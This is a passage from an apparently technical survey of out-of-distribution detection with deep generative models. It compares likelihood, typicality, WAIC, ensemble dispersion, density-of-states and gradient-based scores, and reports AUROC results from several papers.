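|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 198 | 5.29 |
| 1 | 74 | 4.80 |
| 1.5 | 21 | 4.17 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 3.30 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.65 |
| 3.3 | 0.004 | −0.15 |

The values in the last row are impossible, because the disagreement score cannot fall below 1 and the entropy cannot fall below 0. The formula for the disagreement score reaches 1 at σ = √(log 200), about 2.3 nats, and the formula for the entropy reaches 0 at σ = √(2 log 200), about 3.26 nats.

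The formulas become inaccurate somewhat before the two limits, which mark only roughly where the scores flatten out. The average squared likelihood depends mainly on models about 2σ standard deviations above the mean, but the highest of 200 models is usually only about 2.75 standard deviations above it. Once σ passes about 1.4, the ensemble lacks most of these models, and the real disagreement score falls more slowly than the table suggests. The entropy formula stays accurate up to a larger σ because the entropy depends on models only about σ standard deviations above the mean.

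This range is very narrow for images. A standard deviation of 3.26 nats is about 0.0015 bits per dimension for a color image of 32 by 32 pixels. Using more models barely widens the range, since a million of them would raise the entropy's limit only from 3.26 to 5.26 nats.

Past the limit, one model has most of the weight, and both scores depend almost entirely on that model's lead over the runner-up, g, measured in nats. The disagreement score is then about 1 + 2e⁻ᵍ and the entropy about (1 + g)e⁻ᵍ. With 200 models, the lead averages about a third of a standard deviation. Two images with standard deviations of 40 and 400 nats would typically both have a disagreement score of 1.00 and an entropy of 0.00, but their standard-deviation scores would still differ by a factor of ten.

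Saturation preserves some of the order, because a wider spread tends to put the leading model further ahead. But this lead is a single gap between two models, and it varies a lot by chance, roughly following an exponential distribution. The table compares the AUROCs, assuming all familiar images share one spread and all unfamiliar images share another.

| Spread for unfamiliar images, relative to familiar ones | Standard deviation, 200 models | Standard deviation, 5 models | Disagreement or entropy, saturated, 200 models |
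|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 91 | 57 | 52 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 77 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 67 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 83 |

The standard deviation uses all the log-likelihoods, so with 200 models it is precise to about 5%. With five models it is much noisier, but it still beats a saturated score based on 200 models. Real spreads differ from image to image, which lowers all these figures. In Glazunov and Zarras's tests with Bayes by Backprop and SGHMC, the standard deviation ranked first, entropy second and disagreement third, which is the order partial saturation would produce.

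The standard deviation's range also makes it sensitive to outliers, which is the suspected reason it fails with SWAG. Suppose 199 models give an image a log-likelihood of −1,000 nats and the last gives it −1,100. The standard deviation is 7.1 nats, which suggests an unfamiliar image, but the disagreement score is 199 out of 200, which suggests a familiar one. If the last model gives −900 instead, the standard deviation is still 7.1 nats, but the disagreement score drops to 1.

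### An ensemble that agrees

None of these formulas helps unless the models disagree more about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. In the first row of the last table, where they disagree equally about both, every score has an AUROC of 50 regardless of the number of models. If they disagree half as much about unfamiliar images, the standard deviation has an AUROC of about 10 with five models and nearly 0 with 200, because a more precise estimate of the disagreement ranks unfamiliar images below familiar ones more consistently.

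Random error in the likelihood estimates can hide a real difference in spread across models. Suppose the true standard deviations are 1 nat for familiar images and 2 nats for unfamiliar ones, and each estimate adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 nats. The observed standard deviations are 5.1 and 5.4 nats, and the AUROC with 200 models falls from nearly 100 to 78. In a VAE, the noise may be larger for unfamiliar images, in which case it helps separate the two groups.

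Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato acknowledge in a footnote that perfect density models would all agree in assigning an OOD input low likelihood. Their score therefore needs models that are imperfect in different ways. Networks with the same architecture, trained on the same images, may well make the same mistakes.

Distance from the training data does not guarantee disagreement either. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) points out that uncertainty about a model's parameters depends on which parameter settings are plausible, not on distance alone. In its example, a linear classifier cannot be very uncertain about an input far from its decision boundary, even if the input is also far from all the training data, because all the plausible boundaries put it on the same side.

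The models in an ensemble can disagree by much less than the error they share, as a test in particle physics shows. *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* (2026) tests whether the disagreement within ensembles of normalizing flows can account for their errors. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the disagreement in the largest ensemble, which had 128 flows, could account for them. The paper also used a description of particle jets that has four dimensions, while images have hundreds of times as many. For the jets, the uncertainty about the weights was negligible compared with the flow's misfit, and the goodness-of-fit test rejected the model.

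Newer generative models may give even more similar results when trained separately. In *The Amazing Stability of Flow Matching*, Briq, Kamp and colleagues (2026) trained two flow matching models on random sets of celebrity photographs with no image in common. Starting from the same noise, the two models produced nearly identical faces. Matched pairs had an average similarity of 0.69, as measured by a face-recognition network, compared with 0.34 for unrelated pairs. Even a model trained on a different collection of faces produced recognizably similar ones, scoring 0.58. These experiments compared generated images, not likelihoods of unfamiliar ones, so they don't show directly that a dispersion score would fail. But the paper also cites work on diffusion models, a closely related family, in which the likelihood stayed nearly constant across models trained on random halves of the data. If networks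 trained on different images give such similar results, networks that differ only in their random starting weights could easily assign similar likelihoods to an unfamiliar image, such as a house number.

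## Whether typical sets explain the failure of likelihood

A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns high density to images of house numbers, and there are two possible explanations. The model may be right, and the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images may also have high density there, but over so small a volume that samples from it never include a house number. Or the true density there may be zero, and the model may have estimated it badly. The typicality test was proposed with the first explanation, while scores based on disagreement between models make more sense under the second.

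In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues wrote about the typical set of the model, without discussing whether the model estimates the density well. Later papers applied the argument to the data distribution itself. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, call this the typical set hypothesis and reject it. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who reran the batch test.)

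### Every score has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues first prove that no score for single inputs can detect every unfamiliar distribution, even a score that uses the true density p. The proof constructs a distribution q that the score misses:

1. Group all possible inputs by their score.
2. Within some of the groups, shift probability from some inputs to others, but keep each group's total the same. The result is q.
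3. The scores now have the same distribution under p and q, although p and q differ.
4. Every threshold therefore flags the same share of inputs from both, and the AUROC is exactly 50.

In their example, p is a standard Gaussian in two dimensions and the score is the log-density, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Reflecting every point in the second and fourth quadrants into the first and third empties half the plane but doesn't change any point's distance from the origin. Moving every point along a circle centered at the origin until it reaches a diagonal line also preserves its distance, so the likelihood cannot distinguish either resulting distribution from p.

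Typicality also fails on both, because it is a function of the log-likelihood. The paper also claims that typicality is no better than guessing whenever the likelihood is no better than guessing, which is too strong. The claim holds when the log-likelihoods of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs have the same distribution, as they do here. When the two distributions differ only in spread, typicality can do better than guessing even though the likelihood does not.

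The construction also works against WAIC and the dispersion scores, since each is a fixed function of the image for a given ensemble. So we can't say one of these scores is better than another without specifying which unfamiliar distributions matter. But the proof has little bearing on images of house numbers, because its q contains only inputs that p can also produce, in different proportions.

### The case against typical sets

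The support of a distribution is roughly the set of inputs where its density is positive. If the true CIFAR-10 density is high at images of house numbers, then those images lie in the support of CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues draw two consequences from this overlap and find both implausible.

No detector could separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly, because some images could have come from either, but the unavoidable error may be far too small to notice. For example, suppose the familiar data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the unfamiliar data follow a Gaussian with half the standard deviation. Their supports overlap everywhere, and in practically every pair the unfamiliar sample has the higher likelihood under the familiar distribution. Yet the two sets of samples lie at radii of about 55 and 28, and a threshold at 37 is about 26 standard deviations of the radius from each,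 so a typicality test would make almost no errors.

The other consequence is that a wrong model could detect out-of-distribution data better than a perfect one. If the true density is p and the out-of-distribution data come from a known distribution q, the ratio p/q gives the best possible ranking, so a model proportional to p/q detects those data better than p itself. Zhang and colleagues showed this with networks by treating a Glow pretrained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and training a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fitted worse, with 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but its likelihood detected CelebA with an AUROC of 98, compared with 96 for the true density.

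This seems less odd once one separates fitting the familiar data from detecting unfamiliar data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example in which the familiar data have mean 0, the unfamiliar data have mean 2, and both have unit variance. The correct model, a Gaussian centered at 0, gets an AUROC of 85.5 because it also treats values far below zero as suspicious. Moving the model's center toward minus infinity ruins the fit but raises the AUROC to 92.1, the best any score can do here. So the second consequence seems to me to be a fact about detection rather than a reason to doubt that the supports overlap.

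Their remaining objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose 100 independent binary values are each 1 with probability 75%. As with the biased coin, the most probable sequence, all ones, lies outside the typical set, whose members have about 75 ones. If the all-ones sequence replaces a member with exactly 75 ones, the set stays the same size but has slightly more probability, since all ones is about 850 billion times as probable as the sequence it replaced. Small size and high probability therefore cannot be the reason to prefer the typical set.

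Li and colleagues similarly point out that whether a vector is typical of a Gaussian depends on the statistic used. The origin is highly atypical in length. But the average of a vector's coordinates is also nearly constant across samples, and by that measure the origin is perfectly typical, while the vector of all ones, which lies exactly on the Gaussian shell, is about 55 standard deviations from the mean.

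A run of 100 ones is suspicious because some plausible alternative, such as a stuck sensor, would produce it far more often. The typicality test therefore depends on an unstated assumption about the alternatives, as every test must, according to the impossibility result.

### The case for misestimation

Zhang and colleagues think it is more reasonable to assume that the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many draws. They concede that this cannot be tested. If they are right, a perfect model would assign zero density to every house number, so likelihood alone would be enough to detect them all, and the observed failure must come from errors in the model.

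They use a small calculation to answer the objection that a model with so much density on house numbers ought to generate some. In it, the true distribution gives equal probability to a million familiar inputs, and the model moves 1% of that probability to 10,000 unfamiliar ones. Each unfamiliar input then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each familiar one, so the likelihood has an AUROC of 0. But 99% of the model's samples are still familiar inputs, and its average log-likelihood on familiar data falls by only 0.01 nats. With 100 unfamiliar inputs instead of 10,000, moving 0.01% of the probability gives the same AUROC, and the average log-likelihood falls by only 0.0001 nats.

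The same arithmetic works for images. Glow's log-density is about 2,290 nats higher on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 test images. If the region of house numbers were 47% as wide as the region of CIFAR-10 images in each of 3,072 directions, its volume would be smaller by a factor of about e²³¹⁹, and Glow would generate fewer than one house number per trillion images. This calculation holds whether or not the true density is also high in the house-number region, so the absence of house numbers among a model's samples is equally compatible with both explanations.

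Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained a PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, to raise the likelihood of Fashion-MNIST and lower that of MNIST. Its AUROC for separating the two datasets rose from 9.7 to 100, while the average log-likelihood of held-out clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562 nats. So a network of this kind can fit clothing nearly as well without favoring digits, but ordinary training doesn't produce such a model. This method can't be used to detect unknown inputs because it needs MNIST images for training.

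*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) had already attributed the failure of likelihood to models that cannot match the data. In its example, a single Gaussian fitted to data with separate modes peaks at zero, which is highly atypical of the data. Laine and Tomlin's mixture models had the same kind of error when they put probability in the gaps between clusters.

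On this view, the typicality test is still useful because it detects images to which the model wrongly assigns too much density. Their likelihoods are well above the training average, so a two-sided threshold flags them. The test's successes are therefore not evidence that typical sets explain why likelihood fails.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that existing architectures share a bias when trained by maximum likelihood. The members of an ensemble would then make the same error, which neither the variance in WAIC nor any other measure of dispersion can reveal. Their diagnosis therefore supports ensembles less than it first seems to, even though the disagreement score of Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato is also based on distrust of the density.

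### A test for leftover correlation

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, defend the models. They agree that typicality had not yet worked for single inputs in general, but they blame the test. The theory needs a long sequence of independent values, and turning one photograph into such a sequence requires a nearly perfect model. They therefore ask for less, namely a sequence whose values are uncorrelated, which statisticians call white noise:

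1. Read the image as a sequence of 3,072 values and predict each value from the ones before it.
2. Subtract the prediction and divide by the expected size of the error. For familiar images and a correct model, these residuals are white noise.
3. For each lag l, estimate the correlation ρ_l between residuals that are l places apart.
4. Compute 3,072 · Σ ρ_l², known as the Box–Pierce statistic, and treat high values as OOD.

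Wang and colleagues use only the 12 lags that are multiples of 96, up to 1,200, because a pixel value and the one directly below it are 96 places apart. If the residuals were independent Gaussian values, the statistic would average about 12, with a standard deviation of about 5. A correlation of 0.1 at one lag would add 31 to the statistic.

The test can catch inputs that typicality misses. Suppose the squares of the first two residuals sum to 2 and the remaining residuals repeat that pair. The squares then average exactly 1, so the sequence lies on the Gaussian shell, but the repetition produces an obvious correlation at lag 2.

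The table gives AUROCs for a deep autoregressive network and a multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels. The Gaussian amounts to predicting each pixel value with a linear formula. The two-sided score, which is nearly the same as the typicality score, is the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the median log-likelihood of familiar images.

| Training data→OOD data | Deep model: likelihood | Two-sided | Correlation | Gaussian: likelihood | Two-sided | Correlation |
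|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→CelebA | 88 | 77 | 97 | 77 | 69 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 16 | 69 | 83 | 2 | 76 | 95 |
| CelebA→CIFAR-10 | 82 | 84 | 85 | 72 | 70 | 90 |
| CelebA→SVHN | 15 | 78 | 93 | 3 | 80 | 99 |
| TinyImageNet→CIFAR-10 | 28 | 55 | 85 | 11 | 64 | 92 |
| TinyImageNet→SVHN | 5 | 93 | 62 | 0 | 81 | 99 |

The correlation test beats the two-sided score in ten of the twelve comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models contain the information needed to recognize these images, so the failure of likelihood does not prove that the models are badly calibrated. They add that the Gaussian fails on house numbers as the deep networks do, which suggests that the failure comes from a general property of high-dimensional densities.

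Both inferences are open to objection. A Gaussian is plainly a wrong model of photographs, so misestimation could explain its failure just as well as typical sets could. And if a linear formula is enough to detect house numbers, success on this benchmark is weak evidence of what a deep network has learned. Wang and colleagues accept the second objection and call for harder tests. They removed all vehicle classes and all living-creature classes except insects from CIFAR-100, and used the remaining images as OOD data for CIFAR-10. The correlation test's score fell to 58 with the deep autoregressive model and 60 with the Gaussian, though it reached 84 when they applied the test to the reconstruction errors of a VAE.

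An appendix to *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* adds WAIC to the comparison, using VAEs trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC on SVHN was 14, against 4 for the likelihood, 85 for the two-sided score and 88 for the correlation test. WAIC had done far better with other VAE ensembles on the same pair of datasets, so the result depends heavily on the models. On single-color images, WAIC reached 62 and the correlation test 100. WAIC also separated CIFAR-10's test images from its training images with an AUROC of 63, though a detector should not distinguish the two.

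### When a high likelihood is correct

The true density of photographs is unknown, so Wang and colleagues built a test case where they knew it approximately. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, treated it as the true distribution and drew 80,000 images from it. To make outliers, they set half of the VAE's hidden vector to zero, which moves the vector toward the center of the Gaussian. These outliers have a higher true density than ordinary samples, so a good model should give them a higher likelihood.

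They then trained two models on the samples. A PixelCNN++ gave the outliers higher likelihoods, as the true density does. An energy-based model, which learns an unnormalized density, also did so on average, but its likelihoods for the two groups overlapped much more than the true ones. It was the less accurate model, even though energy-based models had been praised for giving house numbers low likelihoods. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against judging a model by whether it gives outliers a lower likelihood.

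The experiment shows that the first explanation is possible, but not that it applies to house numbers. The "true" distribution was a neural network that assigns some density to every image, so the supports were guaranteed to overlap.

### Why tabular data rarely show the reversal

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) offers what looks like a third explanation, based on the entropy identity that Kim and Yoon later used for flows. The identity holds for any model, so it cannot settle the dispute by itself. With a perfect model, house numbers can have a higher average likelihood than CIFAR-10 only if their divergence from CIFAR-10 is finite, and that divergence is infinite if the supports do not overlap. The entropy account of a perfect model therefore requires the overlap that Zhang and colleagues deny.

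It does suggest where to expect reversals. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) looked for them in tabular data in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* They trained NICE, a simple flow with a constant volume term, on 47 datasets and compared its likelihood with 13 other anomaly detectors. The likelihood had the highest average AUROC, 85.8, against 83.6 for the runner-up. It fell below 50 on only one dataset, where eight of the other detectors did too. Typicality did worse than the plain likelihood on every overall measure, as expected when the likelihood already ranks anomalies below normal data. By the same reasoning, WAIC should have little to correct in such data, although the study did not test ensembles.

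One reason Kim and colleagues give is the number of features. If the features are independent, each adds to the gap in average log-likelihood, so the gap grows in proportion to the number of features, while the random variation grows only as its square root. More features therefore push the AUROC further from 50, whether it is already above or below. Kim and colleagues checked this by reducing images to roughly independent components. Going from 1,024 components to 30 raised the AUROC for CelebA→SVHN from 12 to 47 and lowered it for SVHN→CIFAR-10 from 99 to 85. With SVHN as the OOD dataset, the AUROC stayed below 50 for all three training sets. For CIFAR-10→CelebA, however, it rose from 40 to 67, so reducing the dimensions can sometimes undo a reversal. This does not follow from the argument, and Kim and colleagues attribute the exception to the similar entropies of the two datasets.

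The other reason is correlation between features. By one estimate, CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 11 independent ways, or 0.4% of their 3,072 dimensions, compared with 39% to 81% for several of the tabular datasets. Neighboring pixels are so strongly correlated that a flow can reach a high likelihood by modeling local smoothness alone.

A side experiment by Kim and colleagues gives unusually clean evidence that flows can misestimate likelihood. They trained flows on samples from one Gaussian and tested them on another with a different mean but the same entropy. A perfect model would give the familiar data the higher average likelihood in any number of dimensions. With NICE, however, the AUROC fell toward 50, or chance level, as the dimensions increased into the thousands. The effect disappeared when they changed the activation function, and it did not occur when they swapped the two Gaussians.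 Neither entropy nor typical sets can explain this result, though the error only removed the difference in likelihood between the datasets and didn't reverse it.

### Uniform outliers and learned features

The likelihood is the best possible score if OOD inputs are uniformly distributed wherever familiar ones can occur. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove this in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* by extending an argument of Bishop's. The optimal ranking is by the ratio of the OOD density to the familiar density. Under the uniform assumption the OOD density is constant, so ranking by the ratio is the same as ranking by low likelihood.

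Under that assumption the typicality test can only make detection worse, because the inputs with the highest density are the least likely to be outliers. WAIC would need only its mean term, and the dispersion scores would discard the likelihood, the only quantity that matters. But uniformly distributed pixels are random noise, which the likelihood has always detected. House numbers are concentrated among smooth images, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Uniformity also depends on the coordinates, and a set of images may be spread more evenly in another representation than in pixels.

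Järve and colleagues therefore modeled the internal features of a ResNet-18 image classifier with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise step by step and can supply a likelihood. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the reversal on the house numbers in SVHN disappeared, with an AUROC of 93.3, and the AUROC for CIFAR-100 was 86.5. A simple distance to the nearest training examples in the same features reached 92.7 and 89.7, respectively.

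On ImageNet-200, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the likelihood scored only 52.2 against similar images and 63.8 against very different ones. A Gaussian without correlations did better, with 70.9 and 77.2. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small. Even the good results do not show that likelihood works for a model trained on images alone, since the classifier had learned from labels which features to keep. But they are evidence against high dimension alone as the cause of the failure. Kim and colleagues also got good results from a flow on most of their image and text embeddings, where the image features have 512 dimensions, enough for a Gaussian's samples to lie far from its peak.

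### Better models and shrinking uncertainty

Li and colleagues found that better density models do not always detect out-of-distribution data better, although they should if misestimation were the whole problem. They fitted Gaussians to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 classifier and degraded the fit by gradually replacing the measured covariance with a trivial one. Detection of images from new classes improved at every step. They also trained flows of several sizes on CelebA. The worst-fitting flows detected CIFAR-10 poorly, but beyond some point a better fit lowered the AUROC. Järve and colleagues, by contrast, found that the diffusion model outperformed three cruder density estimators on CIFAR-10, so a better fit can either help or hurt detection.

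Li and colleagues attribute this to what a density measures. In a dataset with equal numbers of dogs and cats, divided among 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, a model that captures every breed correctly would make any dog 100 times less likely than any cat, although both are in-distribution. This weakens every score that depends on the level of the likelihood, including typicality and WAIC. The dispersion scores are unaffected because they don't depend on that level.

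The dispersion scores have a different weakness, because they rely on uncertainty about the weights, which shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited data the posterior collapses, even though unfamiliar images still exist. Li and colleagues showed this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that had a posterior over its last layer. As they added training images, the posterior contracted and detection worsened until it was close to that of a single network. If the same happened in a generative ensemble, the variance in WAIC would vanish, leaving only the mean log-likelihood, and the dispersion scores would be nearly the same for every image.

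The demonstration does not automatically carry over to deep generative models. A last layer has few weights, and the data soon determine them. In a deep generative model, many settings of the weights may fit the training images equally well but assign different densities to house numbers. A density must also add up to 1 over all possible images, whereas a classifier's probabilities add up to 1 over the classes, separately for each image. If unlimited data led every network to the exact density, and house numbers lay outside its support, every network would assign them essentially no density, and the likelihood alone would detect them. Disagreement within an ensemble would not help if the networks converged on the same wrong density, and the flow matching models that gave similar likelihoods after separate training may be close to this case.

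## Typicality measured on several statistics

The 2019 typicality test compares an image with the training data only by log-likelihood. It fails to flag CIFAR-10 images under a Glow model trained on CelebA because their log-likelihoods are about the same as those of faces. The images could still be atypical on another statistic computed from the model, in which case the problem would be the choice of statistic rather than the idea of typicality.

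### Density-of-states estimation

Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure typicality on several statistics at once. The name comes from physics, where the density of states describes how many configurations of a system share a given property, such as energy. The method has four steps:

1. Train a generative model, holding out 10% of the training images to check for memorization.
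2. Compute several statistics of the model for every training image.
3. Fit a distribution to these values. One version uses a kernel density estimator for each statistic, which places a small bell curve on every training value and averages the curves. The other uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the bulk of the training images in the space of all the statistics.
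4. Flag a new image if its values are rare, as measured by the sum of the log-densities or by its position relative to the boundary.

For Glow, the statistics are the latent term, the volume term, and their sum, the log-likelihood. For a VAE, they are the distortion, the rate, the entropy of the encoder's distribution over hidden vectors, the cross-entropy between that distribution and the prior, and an estimate of the log-likelihood from 16 hidden vectors. These statistics overlap, since the rate is the cross-entropy minus the entropy. The kernel version adds the log-densities as if the statistics were independent, so it counts some of the evidence twice.

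Separating the log-likelihood into its latent and volume terms helps because deviations in the two can cancel. Suppose familiar images average −4,000 nats for the latent term and −2,000 for the volume term, each with a standard deviation of 100, while unfamiliar images average −4,400 and −1,600. Both kinds of image average a log-likelihood of −6,000, so a typicality test on the log-likelihood cannot distinguish them, even though each term's average differs by four standard deviations. Morningstar and colleagues found this pattern in a Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues had attributed the failure to the generative models themselves.

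The table gives AUROCs. All the scores used the same trained models.

| Model, training data→OOD data | Likelihood | WAIC | Typicality | Density of states, kernel | Density of states, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10→SVHN | 6.4 | 14.3 | 87.0 | 97.3 | 95.5 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10→CelebA | 91.4 | 92.8 | 84.8 | 97.6 | 99.5 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | 52.0 | 53.2 | 54.8 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Glow, CelebA→CIFAR-10 | 40.4 | 50.7 | 63.4 | 86.1 | 94.9 |
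| Glow, SVHN→CIFAR-10 | 99.0 | 80.2 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 96.2 |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST→MNIST | 93.1 | 95.0 | 90.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| VAE, MNIST→mirrored MNIST | 83.9 | 86.1 | 77.6 | 76.0 | 81.2 |

The extra statistics raised the AUROC for CelebA→CIFAR-10 from 63.4 to 94.9, which suggests that typicality had failed there largely because it used only the log-likelihood. They hardly helped with CIFAR-100. They did slightly worse than the plain likelihood on SVHN→CIFAR-10 and on mirrored digits, where the likelihood was already lower for out-of-distribution inputs.

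WAIC scored 14.3 on CIFAR-10→SVHN, again failing to reproduce the perfect score of 2018, this time in a retest co-authored by Alemi, who also co-authored the WAIC paper. Typicality's 87.0 is close to the 88 that the rule of thumb for flow models gives for a likelihood score of 6.4. The VAE's likelihood did unusually well on Fashion-MNIST→MNIST, probably in part because Morningstar and colleagues had replaced the Bernoulli pixel formula for clothing images, since it handles mid-gray values badly.

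One reason for caution about the CelebA figures is that the SVM version separated mirrored faces from the originals with an AUROC of 98.5, although a mirrored face is about as ordinary as any other. The statistics evidently pick up differences that have little to do with how familiar the content is.

### Adding Rao's score test

Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, wanted statistics that work for any differentiable model, including a PixelCNN, which has no latent or volume term. They combined typicality with Rao's score test, a classical test from 1948. Let g be the gradient of an image's log-likelihood with respect to the model's weights. The test statistic is

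S = gᵀ I⁻¹ g

where I is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ggᵀ over the model's own samples. A large S means that the image pulls strongly on the weights, compared with how strongly images from the model usually do.

Suppose the posterior over the weights is approximately Gaussian, centered on the trained weights, with covariance I⁻¹/n for n training images. To first order, the variance of an image's log-likelihood over this posterior is then S/n, where S is the score statistic. The score test therefore ranks images roughly as the standard-deviation score would with an ensemble drawn from that posterior, but it needs only one trained model.

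The full matrix is too large to compute, so Bergamin and colleagues kept only its diagonal, which they estimated from the squared gradients of the training images. For SVHN→CIFAR-10, the length of the gradient without this rescaling had an AUROC of 26.7 with a PixelCNN++ and 10.1 with a hierarchical VAE (a VAE with several layers of hidden vectors). The score statistic, which includes the rescaling, reached 95.4 and 98.6 with the same two models.

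To combine the tests, they convert each statistic into a p-value, the share of held-out familiar images with a more extreme value. Fisher's method then combines the two p-values into

X² = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂)

If the tests are independent and the image is familiar, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value is p₁p₂(1 − ln p₁p₂). An image with p-values of 1 and 0.001 gets a combined p-value of about 0.008, so the uninformative test weakens the evidence but does not eliminate it. Two p-values of 0.05 combine to about 0.017, which is stronger evidence than either gives alone. Because p-values have no units, the method avoids WAIC's problem of subtracting squared nats from nats.

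The two statistics had a correlation of −0.014 on held-out clothing images under a PixelCNN++, so it seems reasonable to assume they are independent here. The table gives AUROCs for single images, and the figures for the hierarchical VAE are averages over five training runs.

| Model, training data→OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | Score test | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++, Fashion-MNIST→MNIST | 7.6 | 83.1 | 88.2 | 93.7 |
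| Glow, Fashion-MNIST→MNIST | 19.7 | 48.1 | 91.1 | 86.0 |
| Hierarchical VAE, Fashion-MNIST→MNIST | 24.9 | 50.6 | 95.3 | 92.2 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10→SVHN | 15.7 | 65.0 | 70.7 | 73.0 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10→SVHN | 6.3 | 86.5 | 79.4 | 86.8 |
| Hierarchical VAE, CIFAR-10→SVHN | 6.3 | 87.1 | 78.1 | 88.4 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | 52.1 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 58.4 |

The typicality test is near chance in two of the grayscale comparisons, where the score test works well, but it beats the score test in two of the three comparisons on SVHN. The combination is never more than about five points below the better test in this table, and it is sometimes above both. It is useful mainly because nobody knows beforehand which test will fail.

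Bergamin and colleagues also reran density-of-states estimation with its original statistics on their own Glow. It scored 78.2 for CIFAR-10→SVHN, compared with 97.3 and 95.5 in the original paper. The original team had regularized its Glow to limit memorization, which may explain part of this difference. Typicality alone scored 86.2 on Bergamin and colleagues' Glow, so adding statistics made detection worse there.

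### A gradient norm for every layer

*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) measures the gradient separately for each layer of the network. Its Glow model has about 44 million weights, so storing the full Fisher matrix would take roughly 7,700 terabytes. Gradient norms differ between layers by orders of magnitude, so a single overall norm mostly reflects the few layers with the largest gradients. The method fits a normal distribution to the logarithm of each layer's squared norm on held-out images, then scores a new image by summing its log-densities under these distributions. Density-of-states estimation combines its statistics in the same way, but here there are 1,353 of them for Glow.

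Gradients with respect to the weights have a theoretical advantage over the log-likelihood because their norms stay the same when the images are re-encoded, for instance from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. Re-encoding adds a term to each log-likelihood that depends on the image but not on the weights, so the term's gradient with respect to the weights is zero. For 20 CIFAR-10 images, Dauncey and colleagues found that re-encoding changed the log-likelihood by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, a range wider than the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Glow.

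They compared the method with typicality on all 20 ordered pairs of five datasets. With Glow and single images, the layer norms had the higher AUROC in 17 pairs. The largest gain, from 34.7 to 98.6, was for a model trained on German traffic signs and tested on SVHN. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, AUROC rose only from 86.0 to 87.5. With diffusion models, neither method was consistently better, and on the same CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair the layer norms scored 55.7 while typicality scored 90.1.

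### Gradients with respect to the image

Another gradient shows how fast the log-likelihood changes as the pixels change. A simple Gaussian shows what it can add. Suppose an image has 1,536 coarse values, which describe broad areas of light and dark and have a standard deviation of 10, and 1,536 fine values, which describe small details and have a standard deviation of 1. Let A be the sum of the squared coarse values, each measured in its own standard deviations, and B the same sum for the fine values. Then

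log p = constant − (A + B)/2, and gradient norm = √(A/100 + B)

| Image | A | B | Log-likelihood, relative to average | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average familiar image | 1,536 | 1,536 | 0 | 39.4 |
| High contrast, little detail | 2,072 | 1,000 | 0 | 31.9 |

The second image has exactly the average log-likelihood, so its typicality score is zero, the most familiar score possible. But its gradient norm is more than ten standard deviations below the average for familiar images, where one standard deviation is about 0.7. The image resembles the SVHN images whose contrast Zhang and colleagues doubled to defeat the batch test.

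Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, use both statistics to detect damaged photographs. They measure how many standard deviations the log-likelihood and the gradient norm each are from their training averages, then add the two distances to get the normalized score distance. The second image in the example would score 10.6, while familiar images would average about 1.6.

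They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the 19 kinds of corruption in CIFAR-10-C, each at five levels of severity. The table gives AUROCs for three kinds at the highest level and the average over all 19.

| Damage | Likelihood | Gradient norm | Combined distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| Changed contrast | 2.2 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
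| Average, all kinds and levels | 57.7 | 41.6 | 69.3 |

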